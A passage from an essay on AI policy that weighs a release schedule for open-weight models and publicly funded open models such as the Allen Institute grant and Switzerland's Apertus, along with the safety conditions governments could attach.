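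The schedule would help businesses, which can't plan around releases that companies make once and may never repeat. It would also give laboratories a reason to publish models that they now keep closed partly for fear of distillation. But a laboratory could decline the offer. It could also publish a model so old that few people wanted it, so the law would have to define "capable". The law would also have to let a laboratory keep its protection if it missed a date because a model failed the test. Otherwise the schedule would put pressure on the testers to pass the model.

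A more direct approach is to fund open models with public money. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build fully open models for science. The same year, Swiss universities released Apertus, a fully open model trained on a public supercomputer using text in more than 1,000 languages. Such projects meet many needs of researchers and smaller countries without publishing anything near the frontier, and they cost far less than a leading commercial model.

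A government that pays for a model can set conditions that it might struggle to impose by law. It could require the developer to filter out dangerous biology, run a worst-case test like OpenAI's and publish both methods. Other developers could then copy the methods, including those in countries where American and European rules don't apply.
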